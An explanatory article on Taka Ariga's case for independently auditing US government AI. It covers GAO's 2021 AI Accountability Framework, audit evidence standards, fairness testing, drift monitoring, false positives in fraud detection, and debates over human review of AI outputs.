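# Taka Ariga's Public Case for Auditing Government AI

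## Who is Taka Ariga, and what did he bring from auditing to AI?

Taka Ariga is a data scientist who worked for the US federal government from 2019 to 2025. He spent most of that time at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the rest of the government for Congress. He was GAO's first chief data scientist and the lead author of its 2021 guide to auditing AI, the AI Accountability Framework ("the Framework"). He then moved to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to run data and AI. His public argument starts from the idea that agencies should have to produce evidence that their AI does what they intended, and that someone independent should check it. Published ethics principles do not count as evidence. He calls this attitude, which is an auditor's, "trust but verify", and much of what he says about AI only makes sense if you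 know how auditors work.

### How GAO works

GAO, which is headed by the Comptroller General, turned 100 in 2021. It describes its mission as giving Congress fact-based, nonpartisan information that can help the government perform better. Federal law entitles its auditors to see agencies' records, but they cannot give orders. An audit ends in recommendations, which an agency can accept, dispute or ignore. If the agency ignores them, it is up to Congress to act.

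GAO has even less power over private companies. In July 2021 Ariga told Fortune magazine that firms selling AI to the government would have to disclose their training data and explain more about how their software reaches decisions. "People can't hide behind their IP," he said, meaning intellectual property. But according to *Federal watchdog says A.I. vendors need more scrutiny* (Vanian, 2021), GAO planned to encourage Congress to pressure companies that fell short. Ariga admitted that he did not know how the industry would react.

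An audit has four basic steps. The auditor first sets the criteria for judging what the agency did, such as a statute, a policy, or the agency's own stated goals, and then gathers evidence. If the evidence shows that the agency fell short of the criteria, the auditor reports a finding and recommends what the agency should do about it. In GAO's December 2023 audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the criteria were the requirements that federal law and guidance place on agencies implementing AI. The auditors found that the government had not met all of them. For instance, no one had issued government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. In his House testimony the next month, *Artificial Intelligence*, Ariga (2024) said the audit had produced 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

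Auditors do not treat all evidence as equal. GAO separates three kinds in the Framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021): testimonial (what people tell the auditor), documentary (existing records such as contracts, spreadsheets and database extracts) and physical (what the auditor sees on inspection). The evidence must be sufficient, relevant, valid and reliable. Auditors use documents to check testimony, and GAO's 2021 report on facial recognition, which relied on what agencies reported about themselves, illustrates why. The US Probation Office told GAO that it had not used Clearview AI's face-search software during a certain period, but BuzzFeed News, as Vanian noted, had already seen internal Clearview data that contradicted this. Ariga told Vanian that later reports would probably go deeper.

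### The Yellow Book and the Green Book

This work is based on two rulebooks that auditors know by color. The Yellow Book, formally the Government Auditing Standards, covers auditors' own competence, integrity, objectivity and independence, and how they should collect and weigh evidence. Its premise is that officials and the public need to know whether managers obey the law, programs achieve their objectives, and services reach people effectively, efficiently, economically, ethically and equitably.

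According to GAO, an auditor reviewing an AI system's performance asks whether the agency measures how far the system achieves its goals and has controls that give reasonable assurance the technology will work as intended. The auditor also asks whether the agency has compared the system with other ways of reaching the same goals, a question that is easy to forget once an agency has decided it wants AI.

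The Green Book, formally the Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government, is for managers. Internal control is the process an organization's leaders and staff use to get reasonable assurance that the organization will meet its objectives. A simple example is a rule that two people must sign a large payment. "Reasonable assurance" is deliberately well short of a guarantee. The book has 17 principles under five components: the control environment (the organization's discipline and structure), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

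Ariga and his colleagues deliberately wrote the Framework in this language. In *Taka Ariga Interview for CGU Magazine* (2022), he told Revista da CGU, the magazine of Brazil's federal comptroller, that it gave auditors a baseline familiarity with the key concepts. *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, an article from the defense and technology association AFCEA, quotes a similar explanation from Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, a GAO assistant director who worked on the Framework. She said the team used familiar concepts for the four headings so that evaluators and auditors could read the Framework. An auditor who has never worked with a machine learning model still knows how to ask who is in charge, what the plan was, and where the records are.

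Ariga said in the same Brazilian interview that GAO has the technical capacity to evaluate individual models but typically gives no opinion on them. It assesses the AI program as a whole instead.

### Ariga's career

By 2022 Ariga had worked with data for more than 22 years, in private companies as well as government. The Comptroller General set up GAO's Innovation Lab in 2019, and Ariga was its first director. According to Revista da CGU, the Lab's projects included a shared digital ledger for managing grants across agencies, language models that check whether draft reports follow GAO's writing rules, and a simulation of the trade-offs in using digital identity checks to reduce improper payments. By January 2024 the Lab had eight AI projects under way, including a large language model supplemented with GAO's own material.

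GAO built AI partly to be more productive and partly to learn how to audit it. Before the Framework came out, Ariga told a conference that GAO operates "in a duality", both developing new technology and auditing other people's, and that it could not wait for a request from Congress before working out how. The technology reporter Jordan Smith also quoted him as saying that GAO "fundamentally is in the business of verification." GAO had a practical reason to build in-house too. Ariga told the Brazilian magazine that commercial AI products typically did not let GAO do the detailed code reviews that its audit standards call for. The science and technology team he belonged to grew from 49 employees in 2019 to 156 in September 2023.

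In 2024 he left for OPM. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that he joined as chief data officer, overseeing data on a federal workforce of more than two million people, and that the job posting also covered the role of chief AI officer. He had previously checked other people's AI and was now responsible for an agency's own, so his decisions there are a test of his earlier advice.

Ariga left government in 2025. He now runs Sol Imagination, a firm he founded, and has held a fellowship at the Data Foundation, a Washington nonprofit that promotes the use of data in policymaking. INSA's speaker biography, *Taka Ariga*, says the firm helps public and private organizations use data on policy, regulatory and operational problems. So he now sells AI advice, and his business would benefit if agencies had to prove that their AI works. He was already arguing for such proof in 2021, when he was on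 a government salary, which counts in the argument's favor, but his commercial interest is relevant to anything he has said since 2025.

### How GAO made the Framework

The work ran from February 2020 to June 2021. Its main part was a forum on 9 and 10 September 2020, where the Comptroller General brought together 23 experts from 20 organizations. The experts included federal and state auditors, academics, people from IBM and Google's cloud business, and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. GAO's team also held 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. The team found 58 of these by searching work published between January 2013 and the summer of 2020, and experts recommended the other ten.

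GAO counted something as a "key practice" only if two or more independent sources called it important when an organization puts AI to use. The team then applied its own judgment and checked the practice against the Yellow and Green Books. This is a reasonable way to find out what informed people agreed on in 2020, but it doesn't test whether the practices work, because nobody compared agencies that followed them with agencies that did not.

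GAO also mentions "independent validation" of the key practices in its summary. The team sent the draft to subject experts inside GAO and to the forum participants, who were from outside GAO but whose views were already one of the draft's main sources.

### What is in it

GAO arranged the 31 key practices under four principles:

| Principle | Key practices | How GAO divides them | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
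| Governance | 9 | 6 for the organization, 3 for the system | Define roles, responsibilities and authority |
| Data | 8 | 5 on data for building models, 3 on data for running the system | Document where the data came from |
| Performance | 9 | 4 for components, 5 for the whole system | Define metrics that are precise, consistent and reproducible |
| Monitoring | 5 | 3 on continuous monitoring, 2 on keeping or expanding the system | Set how much drift is acceptable |

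Drift here means a change over time in a model's input data, or in how well its outputs match reality, that can make the model less reliable.

Each practice comes with questions to ask and procedures for an auditor to follow. For the last practice, on scaling, the question is whether the agency has worked out the conditions under which it could use the system more widely or for a different problem. The auditor follows a routine that any government auditor would recognize: collecting monitoring results, earlier audits and correspondence, reviewing them to see whether the agency identified and documented those conditions, and then interviewing developers and program managers about whether the conditions are appropriate.

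The practices apply across a life cycle of four phases: design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. An agency defines the system's purpose, collects data, builds and validates one or more models, puts the system into use, and keeps assessing it. The phases can repeat and need not come in order. An agency may retire a system at any point while it is running. Ariga told AFCEA that the life cycle was one of his two main takeaways from the report. The other was that AI is "a team sport", too broad to leave to a data scientist or a program manager alone.

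GAO states that the Framework does not specify exact evaluation criteria or acceptable levels of performance, because these depend on the use, and that it gives no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy risks. This is a striking gap in a document about auditing. The Framework also leaves ethics to each agency, so the auditor checks whether the agency has stated its values and how its process measures up to them. Ariga defended the general approach in FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*, where he said that working through individual uses would have taken decades. He is probably right, but the approach means that an agency will often write much of the standard its auditor then applies. If the agency sets a generous limit for drift, an auditor can question the reasoning, but the Framework provides no numerical limit for comparison.

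### His public statements

GAO published the Framework under its own name. Ariga signed the foreword together with Timothy Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, and Stephen Sanford, its head of strategic planning. His two written testimonies are GAO documents as well and mostly summarize the agency's earlier work. The interviews are closer to Ariga's own voice, though until 2024 he gave them as a GAO official, and in many of them a journalist chose which of his words to print. His main statements, in order as far as their dates allow, are these:

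- **First half of 2021:** talk at the FCW Data and Analytics Summit, before the Framework's release; a press report by Smith.
- **June 2021:** a short video that he introduces, GAO's *Oversight of federal Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems*; full transcript.
- **Mid-2021:** interview with FedScoop on the Framework's release; press report.
- **13 July 2021:** Fortune interview on AI vendors; press report by Vanian.
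- **2021:** joint interview with Khakoo-Mausel for AFCEA; press report.
- **2021:** podcast with Sanford, EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*; written summary only.
- **2021:** podcast, GovCIO Media's *GAO AI Framework Sets Auditing Guidelines*; written summary only.
- **August 2021:** radio conversation with Sanford, Federal News Network's *Accountability of artificial intelligence* (2021); written summary only.
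- **October 2021:** talk at the AI World Government conference; press report.
- **Second half of 2022:** interview with Revista da CGU; full question-and-answer text.
- **16 May 2023:** testimony to the Senate homeland security committee, Ariga (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*; full written statement.
- **30 January 2024:** testimony to the Committee on House Administration by Ariga; full written statement.
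- **Undated, from his GAO years:** slides for government accountants, Ariga, in *Applying Human Intelligence to Realize Sound Artificial Intelligence*; slide text, without the talk.
- **After he left government in 2025:** a law firm's podcast, Hogan Lovells' *How AI is reshaping government*; written summary only.
- **After he left government in 2025:** interview, GovCIO Media's *Taka Ariga's Take on Scaling AI After Public Service*; written summary only.

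## Why does Ariga say ethics principles are not enough?

Ariga made his case most fully in the 2022 interview with Revista da CGU. He said governments using AI must meet a higher standard of accountability because AI-based decisions "can have outsized and opaque impacts" on society. He did not explain either adjective. The impacts can be outsized because a model with a mistake built in can repeat it in every case it handles, while a caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets some cases wrong. In the Framework, GAO attributes opacity to software that is inherently hard to understand and to vendors who keep the details of other products to themselves.

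Ariga then turned to "responsible AI", the movement for AI with explainable outputs, transparent decisions and no unequal effects on different groups. He called these ideals worthwhile but said they are often "qualitative aspirations that lack sufficient details to implement." He had made a similar argument in October 2021 at AI World Government, a conference on public-sector AI, where he asked what such ideals mean to the people who build these systems day to day.

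Several sets of principles already existed by then. An executive order of December 2020 set out nine for federal agencies, the Defense Department had adopted five, and 46 countries had adopted another five from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But principles like these are hard to apply. As GAO notes in the Framework, the Defense Department defines "equitable" as taking deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. An engineer can't learn from that definition which kinds of bias to measure or how much is too much, and an auditor can't use it to judge whether the engineer has done enough.

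Ariga wants specific practices that "can verifiably demonstrate accountability", and he wants someone independent to do the verifying. In the foreword he co-signed to the Framework, he applies "trust but verify" to AI and asks how we can know that it is doing its job if there is no independent way to check.

Most people would agree that the principles are vague, but that doesn't show that outside audits are the solution. Congress could write numerical limits into law, or agencies could just give their engineers better instructions. Ariga must also assume, as auditors tend to, that an agency's own assurance is not good enough even when its instructions are clear.

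### Better instructions, or an outside check?

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, tried to write better instructions. Bryce Goodman of DIU spoke at the same 2021 conference about turning the Pentagon's five principles into terms an engineer can use. His colleague Jared Dunnmon told Federal News Network that the principles were well thought out, but that there was "a wide gap" between stating them and turning them into concrete actions on a given program.

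DIU's answer was a set of worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. According to DIU's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, 11 technology vendors piloted them in 2022. The worksheets are for the vendors, Defense Department officials and DIU program managers who work on a project. They partly address Ariga's complaint that principles are thin, and a completed worksheet would be useful evidence later. But the people who fill it in have a stake in the project, and Ariga wants a check by somebody who doesn't.

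Others also found the Pentagon's principles inadequate, though not all of them wanted auditors. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls the five principles "not sufficient" for implementation and treats standard language and definitions as a foundational task. One participant in GAO's 2020 forum had also complained about the missing vocabulary, saying that people can't develop metrics until they agree on what they want to measure.

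Ariga has also contrasted GAO's Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that NIST, the government's standards institute, published in January 2023. He summarizes GAO's approach as "show us evidence." The contrast is less sharp in NIST's own text, since the accompanying Playbook lists things that organizations can document, such as whether anyone has reviewed the system for compliance with the law. One item, on defining "the regulatory environment—including minimum requirements in laws and regulations", repeats a phrase from GAO's account of its forum almost word for word, and NIST lists GAO's Framework as a resource just below it.

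Both agencies want a written record. NIST's list suggests what the organization itself "can document", while GAO gives the auditor a procedure to go with each question. For legal compliance, the auditor collects the agency's design and implementation documents, reads the relevant laws, assesses whether the agency has controls to ensure the system complies, and interviews managers and lawyers. Ariga is right that his document is built for checking and NIST's is mainly for self-management, though NIST is also interested in evidence.

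### Checking a claim of fairness

Suppose an agency uses a model to screen applications for a benefit. The model flags some applications for extra review, which delays payment, and the agency says the model is fair. Here is how an auditor could test that claim with GAO's questions and procedures:

| What the auditor asks | Records that would answer | What the auditor can check directly |
|---|---|---|
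| How has the agency put its stated values into practice in this system? | Policies, design documents, mission statements | Whether managers, lawyers and program staff describe the same commitment in interviews |
| Do the data represent the people the system serves? | Records of where the data came from, reliability assessments | Statistical analysis of samples of the training data |
| How did developers choose the variables, especially sensitive ones such as demographic categories? | Original and filtered data, records of the selection process | Whether the chosen variables are statistically suitable |
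| Does the system perform differently for different groups? | Results by group, records of attempts to reduce any gap | Test cases run through the model, with error rates compared |
| How do people supervise the system? | Written procedures, workload assessments, test plans | Whether the system gives reviewers accurate information that they can interpret |

The auditor has to begin with what the agency means by "fair", because reasonable definitions conflict. In an invented example, a model screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 ineligible people in the first group and 200 in the second. It flags 80% of the ineligible people and 10% of the eligible people in each group, for a total of 170 people in the first group and 240 in the second. The model passes if the agency defines fairness as eligible applicants in both groups having the same risk of being flagged, but fails if the agency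 defines it as equal rates of flagging overall. Participants in GAO's forum said that the right measure of fairness can depend on a program's purpose, and one said that auditors should use the organization's own definition of bias. If the agency never chose a definition, the auditor has no specific claim to test.

The benefits model could discriminate by race even without data on applicants' race. GAO includes an example in the Framework, from a 2019 study in *Science*. Developers left race out of a model for finding patients who needed extra care, but they used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores and missed many who could have benefited from help. An auditor of the benefits model would look for similar stand-ins among its variables.

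Leaving out sensitive data can also make the test impossible. A participant in GAO's forum pointed out that an agency that says it cares about gender discrimination but deliberately records nothing about gender isn't testing for it. Another said some organizations leave such data out because they fear that collecting it, or trying to correct a bias, will expose them to discrimination claims, and they think it safer not to know. Forum participants wanted auditors to take that legal worry into account. The worry is real, but an agency without the data has no basis for saying that its model is fair.

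If the agency does have the data, the auditor can ask for results by group, since the overall error rate can be low even when one group's is high. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply, 9,000 from a large group and 1,000 from a small one, and the model wrongly flags 3% of the large group and 20% of the small group. The total is 470 people, so the agency can truthfully report that more than 95% of eligible applicants were not wrongly flagged, even though it held up payments to one in five people in the small group.

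The auditor's finding depends on whether the agency has test results by group and what they show. If the agency has none, the auditor reports that it has not shown its model to be fair, and recommends that it define fairness, run the tests and keep the results. The missing results don't establish that the model is unfair, and the auditor shouldn't write as if they did. If the results exist and reveal a large gap that breaks the law or the agency's own policy, the auditor can report a failure in the system itself. The first kind of finding gives Ariga's argument much of its force, because an agency that only publishes principles can call its model fair for years without anybody noticing that it never checked.

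### What makes a record useful

Documents can be wrong or written for show, so auditors look for ones that are hard to produce after the fact. An organization chart may show that an oversight board governs the model. One forum participant suggested also collecting the board's minutes to check whether it meets.

Change logs matter for a similar reason. If the agency changed its benefits model in March, the current model may differ from the one used to reject an applicant in February. GAO's forum participants wanted agencies to keep a snapshot of each version, with its data, settings and assumptions, so that someone could later reproduce a decision. They also wanted to know who made each change, why, and who reviewed it. One participant said that without this history, it is very hard to work out what is going wrong.

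Some of the best evidence comes from outside the development team. Appeals from rejected applicants show where the system goes wrong in practice, and how quickly the agency deals with them shows how seriously it takes accountability. One participant's organization took five years to resolve disputes, and another had a seven-year backlog.

All this record-keeping takes time. GAO lets managers judge how much is needed and says it should vary with the complexity of the process and the risk of the system. A model that can delay someone's rent money needs more documentation than one that sorts internal mail.

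### Vendors and their secrets

When an agency has bought its model, the vendor may hold much of the evidence an auditor needs. In July 2021, Ariga sounded confident that auditors could get it. He told Fortune that companies could not hide behind their intellectual property. He also told Vanian that GAO had met vendors to discuss what an audit might involve and had seen "a lot of nodding heads," though nodding in a meeting doesn't commit a vendor to anything. He added that companies like Clearview AI "absolutely should" expect tougher reviews.

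According to GAO's forum participants, vendors worry that access to source code would let others reverse-engineer their products. Privacy can also be an obstacle to auditing. If a company trained its model on patients' medical records, giving an auditor that data could expose the patients.

By the 2022 Brazilian interview, Ariga was describing GAO's more modest practice of assessing whole programs instead of individual algorithms. Comments from the forum support this approach. One participant warned that audits involving code review might take up to five years, and others said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly even when the auditor has the software, the data and the trained model. Ariga was similarly cautious about GAO's own tools. He said in the same interview that deep learning might find signs of fraud, but that its outputs are "nearly impossible to linearly explain", which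 makes it hard to use them to support an audit finding.

In his May 2023 Senate testimony for GAO, Ariga still listed "limited access to key information due to commercial procurement" as a problem. He was summarizing what experts had said at the 2020 forum, so the line isn't new evidence that vendors were refusing auditors in 2023. But he didn't report any improvement either.

The practical remedy is to agree on access before buying. GAO says in the Framework that contracts should provide appropriate access to data, models and parameters. It cites Canada, whose government keeps the right to examine and test proprietary components when an audit or court case requires it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who had also taken part in GAO's forum, testified alongside Ariga in 2023. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2023), he recommended more modular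 contracts, which split a purchase into smaller pieces, partly because they make AI systems easier to assess and audit.

An auditor who never sees the code can still check the agency's files to see whether it set a goal, tested the product before using it and wrote access rights into the contract. If the auditor can run test applications through the benefits model, they can also compare error rates between groups. They probably can't say why the model flagged a particular applicant, or rule out a flaw that the test cases don't trigger. If the vendor refuses even this kind of testing, the auditor can still criticize the agency for relying on a product it can't check. That puts pressure on the agency, over which GAO has some influence, but the applicant still learns nothing more about the model.

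### Does this reward paperwork?

An agency could do everything GAO asks on paper and still run a bad system. Of the 31 key practices in the Framework, 11 begin with an instruction to assess something, and another 14 begin with verbs such as define, document, catalog or establish. Since the Framework sets no pass marks, an auditor may reward agencies for good paperwork, which they would soon learn to produce.

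This worry has support from GAO's own forum, where participants said there was no consensus on how to define AI principles or turn them into common standards. GAO also quotes NIST as unsure whether there was yet a "sufficient scientific and technical basis" for standards on social and ethical issues. Vagueness makes principles hard to audit against as well as hard to implement, so Ariga's criticism of principles partly applies to auditing, his own remedy.

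More recent work suggests that the problem goes well beyond GAO. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how a system is built and the outcomes it produces, and that few come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. One of the team, Rayid Ghani, had spoken in three sessions of GAO's forum, including the one on criteria. The team criticizes these resources but agrees with Ariga about who should check AI systems. It wants third parties to do it, to prevent conflicts of interest.

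Ho did not raise the paperwork objection at the 2023 hearing, and one of his figures counts against it. His research team had found that 88% of agencies failed to submit required plans on their authority to regulate AI, so the problem there was missing paperwork. Another of his examples fits the objection better. He noted that the Food and Drug Administration appeared to approve AI medical devices on data from a limited number of hospitals. Because an algorithm that works well in one hospital can do much worse in another, a device can pass a formal review and still fail patients elsewhere. Ho concluded that reviewers need technical expertise, which a longer checklist would not supply.

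The best reply in GAO's defense is that the Framework lets auditors do more than read files. They can run test cases through a model, analyze samples of its training data and measure its errors. They can also use criteria from outside the Framework, including discrimination law, established technical standards and the agency's stated objectives. And GAO judges whether a program is effective, which an agency can't show with a policy document.

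This reply works when auditors do the testing, but it is weaker when they lack the skills or access, or don't look below the program level. Even then, they don't have to accept the agency's threshold. GAO tells auditors to ask what justifies the chosen metrics and whether the AI does better than the conventional approach it replaces. In the benefits case, suppose human caseworkers wrongly flagged 8% of eligible applicants in the small group. A model that wrongly flags 20% of them is worse than the caseworkers, even if the agency set its limit at 25%. This comparison doesn't require a national fairness standard, but it does require that someone measured the caseworkers' errors before the model took over.

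## Why does he want AI checked after launch, and how does he weigh risk?

An AI system can pass every test before launch and then get worse even if no one changes it, usually because of drift. GAO defines data drift as a statistical difference between the incoming data and the training data, and model drift as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predictions. But a fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so in practice model drift often means that the correct answer has changed.

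Suppose a model that screens benefit applications has learned that people who move twice in a year are often ineligible. Then a flood hits the region. Many more applicants have now moved twice, which is data drift. Most of them are eligible, so the old link between moving and ineligibility no longer holds, which is model drift. The model still flags them, which delays payments to people who have just lost their homes. One participant in GAO's 2020 forum gave a real example, saying that a system trained on 2019 traffic patterns might not have been useful in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic.

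Ariga complains that government technology teams tend to deploy a system and move on to the next one. In Pondering AI's *Orchestrating Public Sector AI with Taka Ariga*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said that AI is not "set it and forget it." His GAO colleague Khakoo-Mausel told AFCEA that monitoring has to be continuous because the model is evolving. Models do change when an agency retrains them or a vendor updates them, but the flood example shows that a model that stays the same also needs monitoring.

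How often to check depends on the use. GAO wants more frequent monitoring where a wrong output does more damage. It also contrasts software that recognizes objects in images with software that detects phishing emails. Unlike objects in images, phishers change their tactics to avoid detection. Fraud detection has the same problem, since people who cheat a benefits program can learn what gets them caught.

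### The monitoring cycle

Ariga described a cycle of checks in the Pondering AI interview. He was talking mainly about chatbots, while GAO's chapter on monitoring refers to predictive models, but the two mostly fit together:

| Step | What Ariga said in 2026 | Closest practice in the Framework | What an auditor would collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record use | Capture all prompts and responses, and perhaps use AI to check them | Plan continuous or routine monitoring | Monitoring plans, schedules and tracking documents |
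| Ask users | Find out whether responses were helpful and relevant | None under monitoring, but a question under performance covers feedback | Test methods and performance data |
| Compare with the purpose | Make sure the system still does what the agency intended | Set an acceptable range of drift and reassess the system's usefulness | Documents showing how the agency chose the range |
| Correct and document | Keep improving the system | Document monitoring results and corrective actions | Monitoring results and change logs |
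| Shut down | Do so when the system is no longer useful | Decide how to judge when to retire it, and how to do it | Evaluations, including inspector general audits |

Ariga didn't mention documenting corrections in the interview, but GAO says an agency should record what went wrong, what it did and how the output changed. The agency may also record how often it had to step in. An auditor can then see whether the same repair is needed every month, which the latest accuracy figure wouldn't reveal.

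User feedback is the weakest of these checks because users only report the errors they notice. Ariga brought up the lawyers whom judges have sanctioned for citing cases that don't exist. Those lawyers would presumably have rated the chatbot's answers as helpful. In the benefits example, the users are caseworkers, and the people whose payments are late may have no way to give feedback.

A system can also outlive its usefulness while remaining accurate. GAO notes that changes in laws, resources or risks can make an alternative more attractive, so an agency should plan in advance how it will decide whether to retire a system. Someone also needs the authority to retire it. In *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, Sidney (2026), an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argues that agencies should know before deployment who has the power to stop a system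 that starts to drift or misfire. GAO had made a similar recommendation in 2021, when it included delegating authority for timely corrections in one of its key governance practices.

Expanding a system creates a problem similar to drift, except that the agency causes the change. When an agency starts using its model in a new state, the data changes suddenly, and monitoring results from the old state may be of little use there.

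### Does the job need AI at all?

This monitoring takes staff and money for as long as the system runs, which is one reason Ariga wants agencies to consider doing without AI. In slides from his time at GAO, he listed three questions for an agency to ask. The first was "Is there a simpler (non-AI) solution to the problem?" The others were how to decide between what the agency could do and what it should do, and whether "you own AI" or it owns you.

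On the podcast, he expanded on the first question, saying an agency should start with a bottleneck, then ask whether fixing it requires AI and is worth the added complexity. At the Innovation Lab, he would also ask how many people would benefit if a project succeeded and who would look after it once the Lab had finished. GAO had studied how many software products, AI or otherwise, it could turn into full working systems, and he said "the short answer was one." He concluded that having 30 or more prototypes was probably wasteful, although he accepted that staff learned from building them.

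If a problem does need AI, the next question is how much harm a mistake could do. Ariga sorts government uses into three groups:

- **Personal productivity:** for example, summarizing or transcribing meetings.
- **Operations:** for example, writing software or looking for fraud and waste.
- **Agency missions:** for example, getting intelligence to soldiers or connecting veterans with the right benefits. Here, he said, "somebody might die" if the agency gets it wrong, or it might violate someone's privacy or civil liberties.

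This is a sensible way to start sorting uses, and it fits GAO's advice to match monitoring to the impact of an error. But it ranks uses by the harm a wrong answer does, and AI can cause harm even when its answer is right. An employee who asks a public chatbot to polish a colleague's performance review is using AI for personal productivity, which is in the lowest group, but is also sending the colleague's personal information outside the agency. Ariga knows this, and in the same interview he called browser-based ChatGPT "probably one of the most gnarly use cases" for government. He acted on that worry at OPM.

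Fraud detection doesn't fit neatly either. Ariga puts it under operations, but in a March 2026 Data Foundation podcast, *Taka Ariga on Using AI to Combat Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, he said an error could keep somebody from getting a benefit they deserve. It would be safer to rank each use by what an error would do to people and how many people it would likely affect.

### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

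The number of people matters because fraud is rare. In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims, or 900, but also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 legitimate ones, or 4,950. Investigators therefore get 5,850 flags, of which only about 15% are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is and how often the tool flags honest people:

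| Fraudulent claims | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Frauds caught | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Ariga cited an estimate from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that up to 5% of revenue is usually lost to fraud, and mistakenly inferred that 95% of transactions are usually fine. The 5% is a share of money, not of transactions. If fraudulent claims are five times as large as honest ones on average, 1% of claims can account for about 5% of the money. His broader point still holds, and if fraud is rarer than he implied, false positives are an even bigger problem than he suggested.

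A tool can be useful even if only 15% of its flags are right. An investigator who picked claims at random would find fraud in one out of 100, so the flags make the search 15 times as productive. That could be worthwhile if a flag only leads to a quick second look, but if it stops payment, 4,950 honest people have to wait. Ariga said compliance staff had told him that if all he could offer was a pile of false positives, "I almost rather you didn't do it." An accounting researcher interviewed by Gies College of Business (2025) at the University of Illinois similarly thinks AI should only narrow the possibilities.

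Better training data would help, but Ariga explained that a claim is not legally fraud until a court rules that it is, so developers have few confirmed cases to train on and many suspicious ones that nobody has tracked. Some teams therefore use unsupervised learning, which looks for unusual transactions without needing examples of fraud. In healthcare, though, treatment varies so much between patients that an unusual claim may just reflect an unusual illness. Ariga had told Revista da CGU in 2022 that details of fraud are typically sparse and that vendors in this market hype their products.

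The fraud that the tool misses makes monitoring harder still. In the original example, the tool did not flag 94,150 claims, of which 100 were fraudulent, so investigators who checked 1,000 of these at random would expect to find about one fraud. If the number of frauds the tool catches falls from 900 to 700, either there is less fraud or the tool has drifted, and the agency can't tell which from the flags alone. If the tool has drifted, the random check should find about three frauds instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agency can watch for data drift fairly easily because it only needs the inputs. To detect model drift, it needs the right answers, which are hard to get in exactly the kind of work where opponents adapt.

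### Does a person have to review the output?

In 2022, Ariga told Revista da CGU it was GAO's ethos that "humans must always be in the loop and never out of the loop." He said GAO built AI only to support audit procedures, never to replace professional judgment. He later described to Pondering AI how this was meant to work in the Lab's tools. The model had to set out its plan for the user to approve before it went ahead. It then had to explain its reasoning and remind the user to check the answer.

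By 2026 he was complaining about the assumption that having a human in the loop solves the problem. His clearest exception was cybersecurity, where AI can go through millions of log entries and cut off a suspicious user at once. If it has to wait for a person's approval, "it may be too late."

This exception is consistent with what he said in 2022, when he was describing how GAO did its own audits. An auditor can usually spend an afternoon checking a finding, but someone defending a network may have less than a minute. GAO also never demanded that the agencies it audits have a human approve every output. In the Framework, GAO asks how the agency has considered "an appropriate degree of human involvement", which could be very little.

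He also argued that human review is "meaningless" if the reviewers don't understand that AI deals in probabilities and may give different answers on different days. He had raised this concern before, less bluntly. In 2022 he listed the supply of workers who could interpret such outputs among the government's difficulties, and Ariga (2023) warned in his Senate testimony that managing AI responsibly would be challenging without the necessary skills.

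His real change of mind is about fraud risk assessment, in which auditors list the ways someone could commit fraud before they plan their tests. This work calls for professional judgment, so it falls under the 2022 rule. He said "always" in 2022, but in March 2026 he asked on the Data Foundation podcast whether fraud risk assessment always needs a human in the loop. He still wanted people to draw up the audit plan from the AI's list. He was speaking for GAO in 2022, so his own view may have been less strict even then.

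### The experiment behind his doubt

Ariga based the question on a research paper from March 2025. By his account, the researchers asked experienced auditors to list fraud risks based on a known fraud case, and gave half of them access to generative AI. The auditors with AI found twice as many risks, and twice as many highly relevant ones, in 30% less time. When the researchers repeated the test with interns who had about a month's experience, interns with AI could outperform experienced auditors without it. The researchers also tested the AI alone, and preliminary results showed no material difference between it and experienced auditors who used it.

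Wyle (2025), a Thomson Reuters audit executive, summarized what appears to be the same study in *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs*. He also reports that novices with AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and adds that experienced auditors with AI did better than novices with AI. He gives no figures, so he doesn't confirm the doubling or the 30%, and he doesn't mention a test of AI alone. Neither man named the paper or said how many auditors took part. Wyle's account gives some support to the ranking of the groups, but Ariga's numbers are best treated as his recollection of the paper.

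Even if his numbers are right, they don't show whether AI can do this work without people. If the total number of risks and the number of highly relevant ones both doubled, the number of less relevant ones doubled too. An auditor who would have listed ten risks, four of them highly relevant, now has 20, including 12 less relevant ones to sort through. This is a milder form of the false-positive problem that Ariga warns about in fraud detection. The researchers also used a known case, which the AI may have come across in training if it was famous, so a new fraud would be a harder test.

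If, as the two accounts suggest, AI alone did about as well as experienced auditors with AI, and novices with AI did worse than those auditors, then the novices probably made the AI's work worse. That would support Ariga's point about untrained reviewers. But "not materially different" can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

Other evidence from 2025 is less favorable to AI working alone. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, asked three AI models to assess the audit risks of a fictional company. Their answers differed, and one model missed that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might point to weak controls. ICAEW concluded that the output needed human judgment. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well catch such signs, but auditors would still need a way to choose between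 models that disagree.

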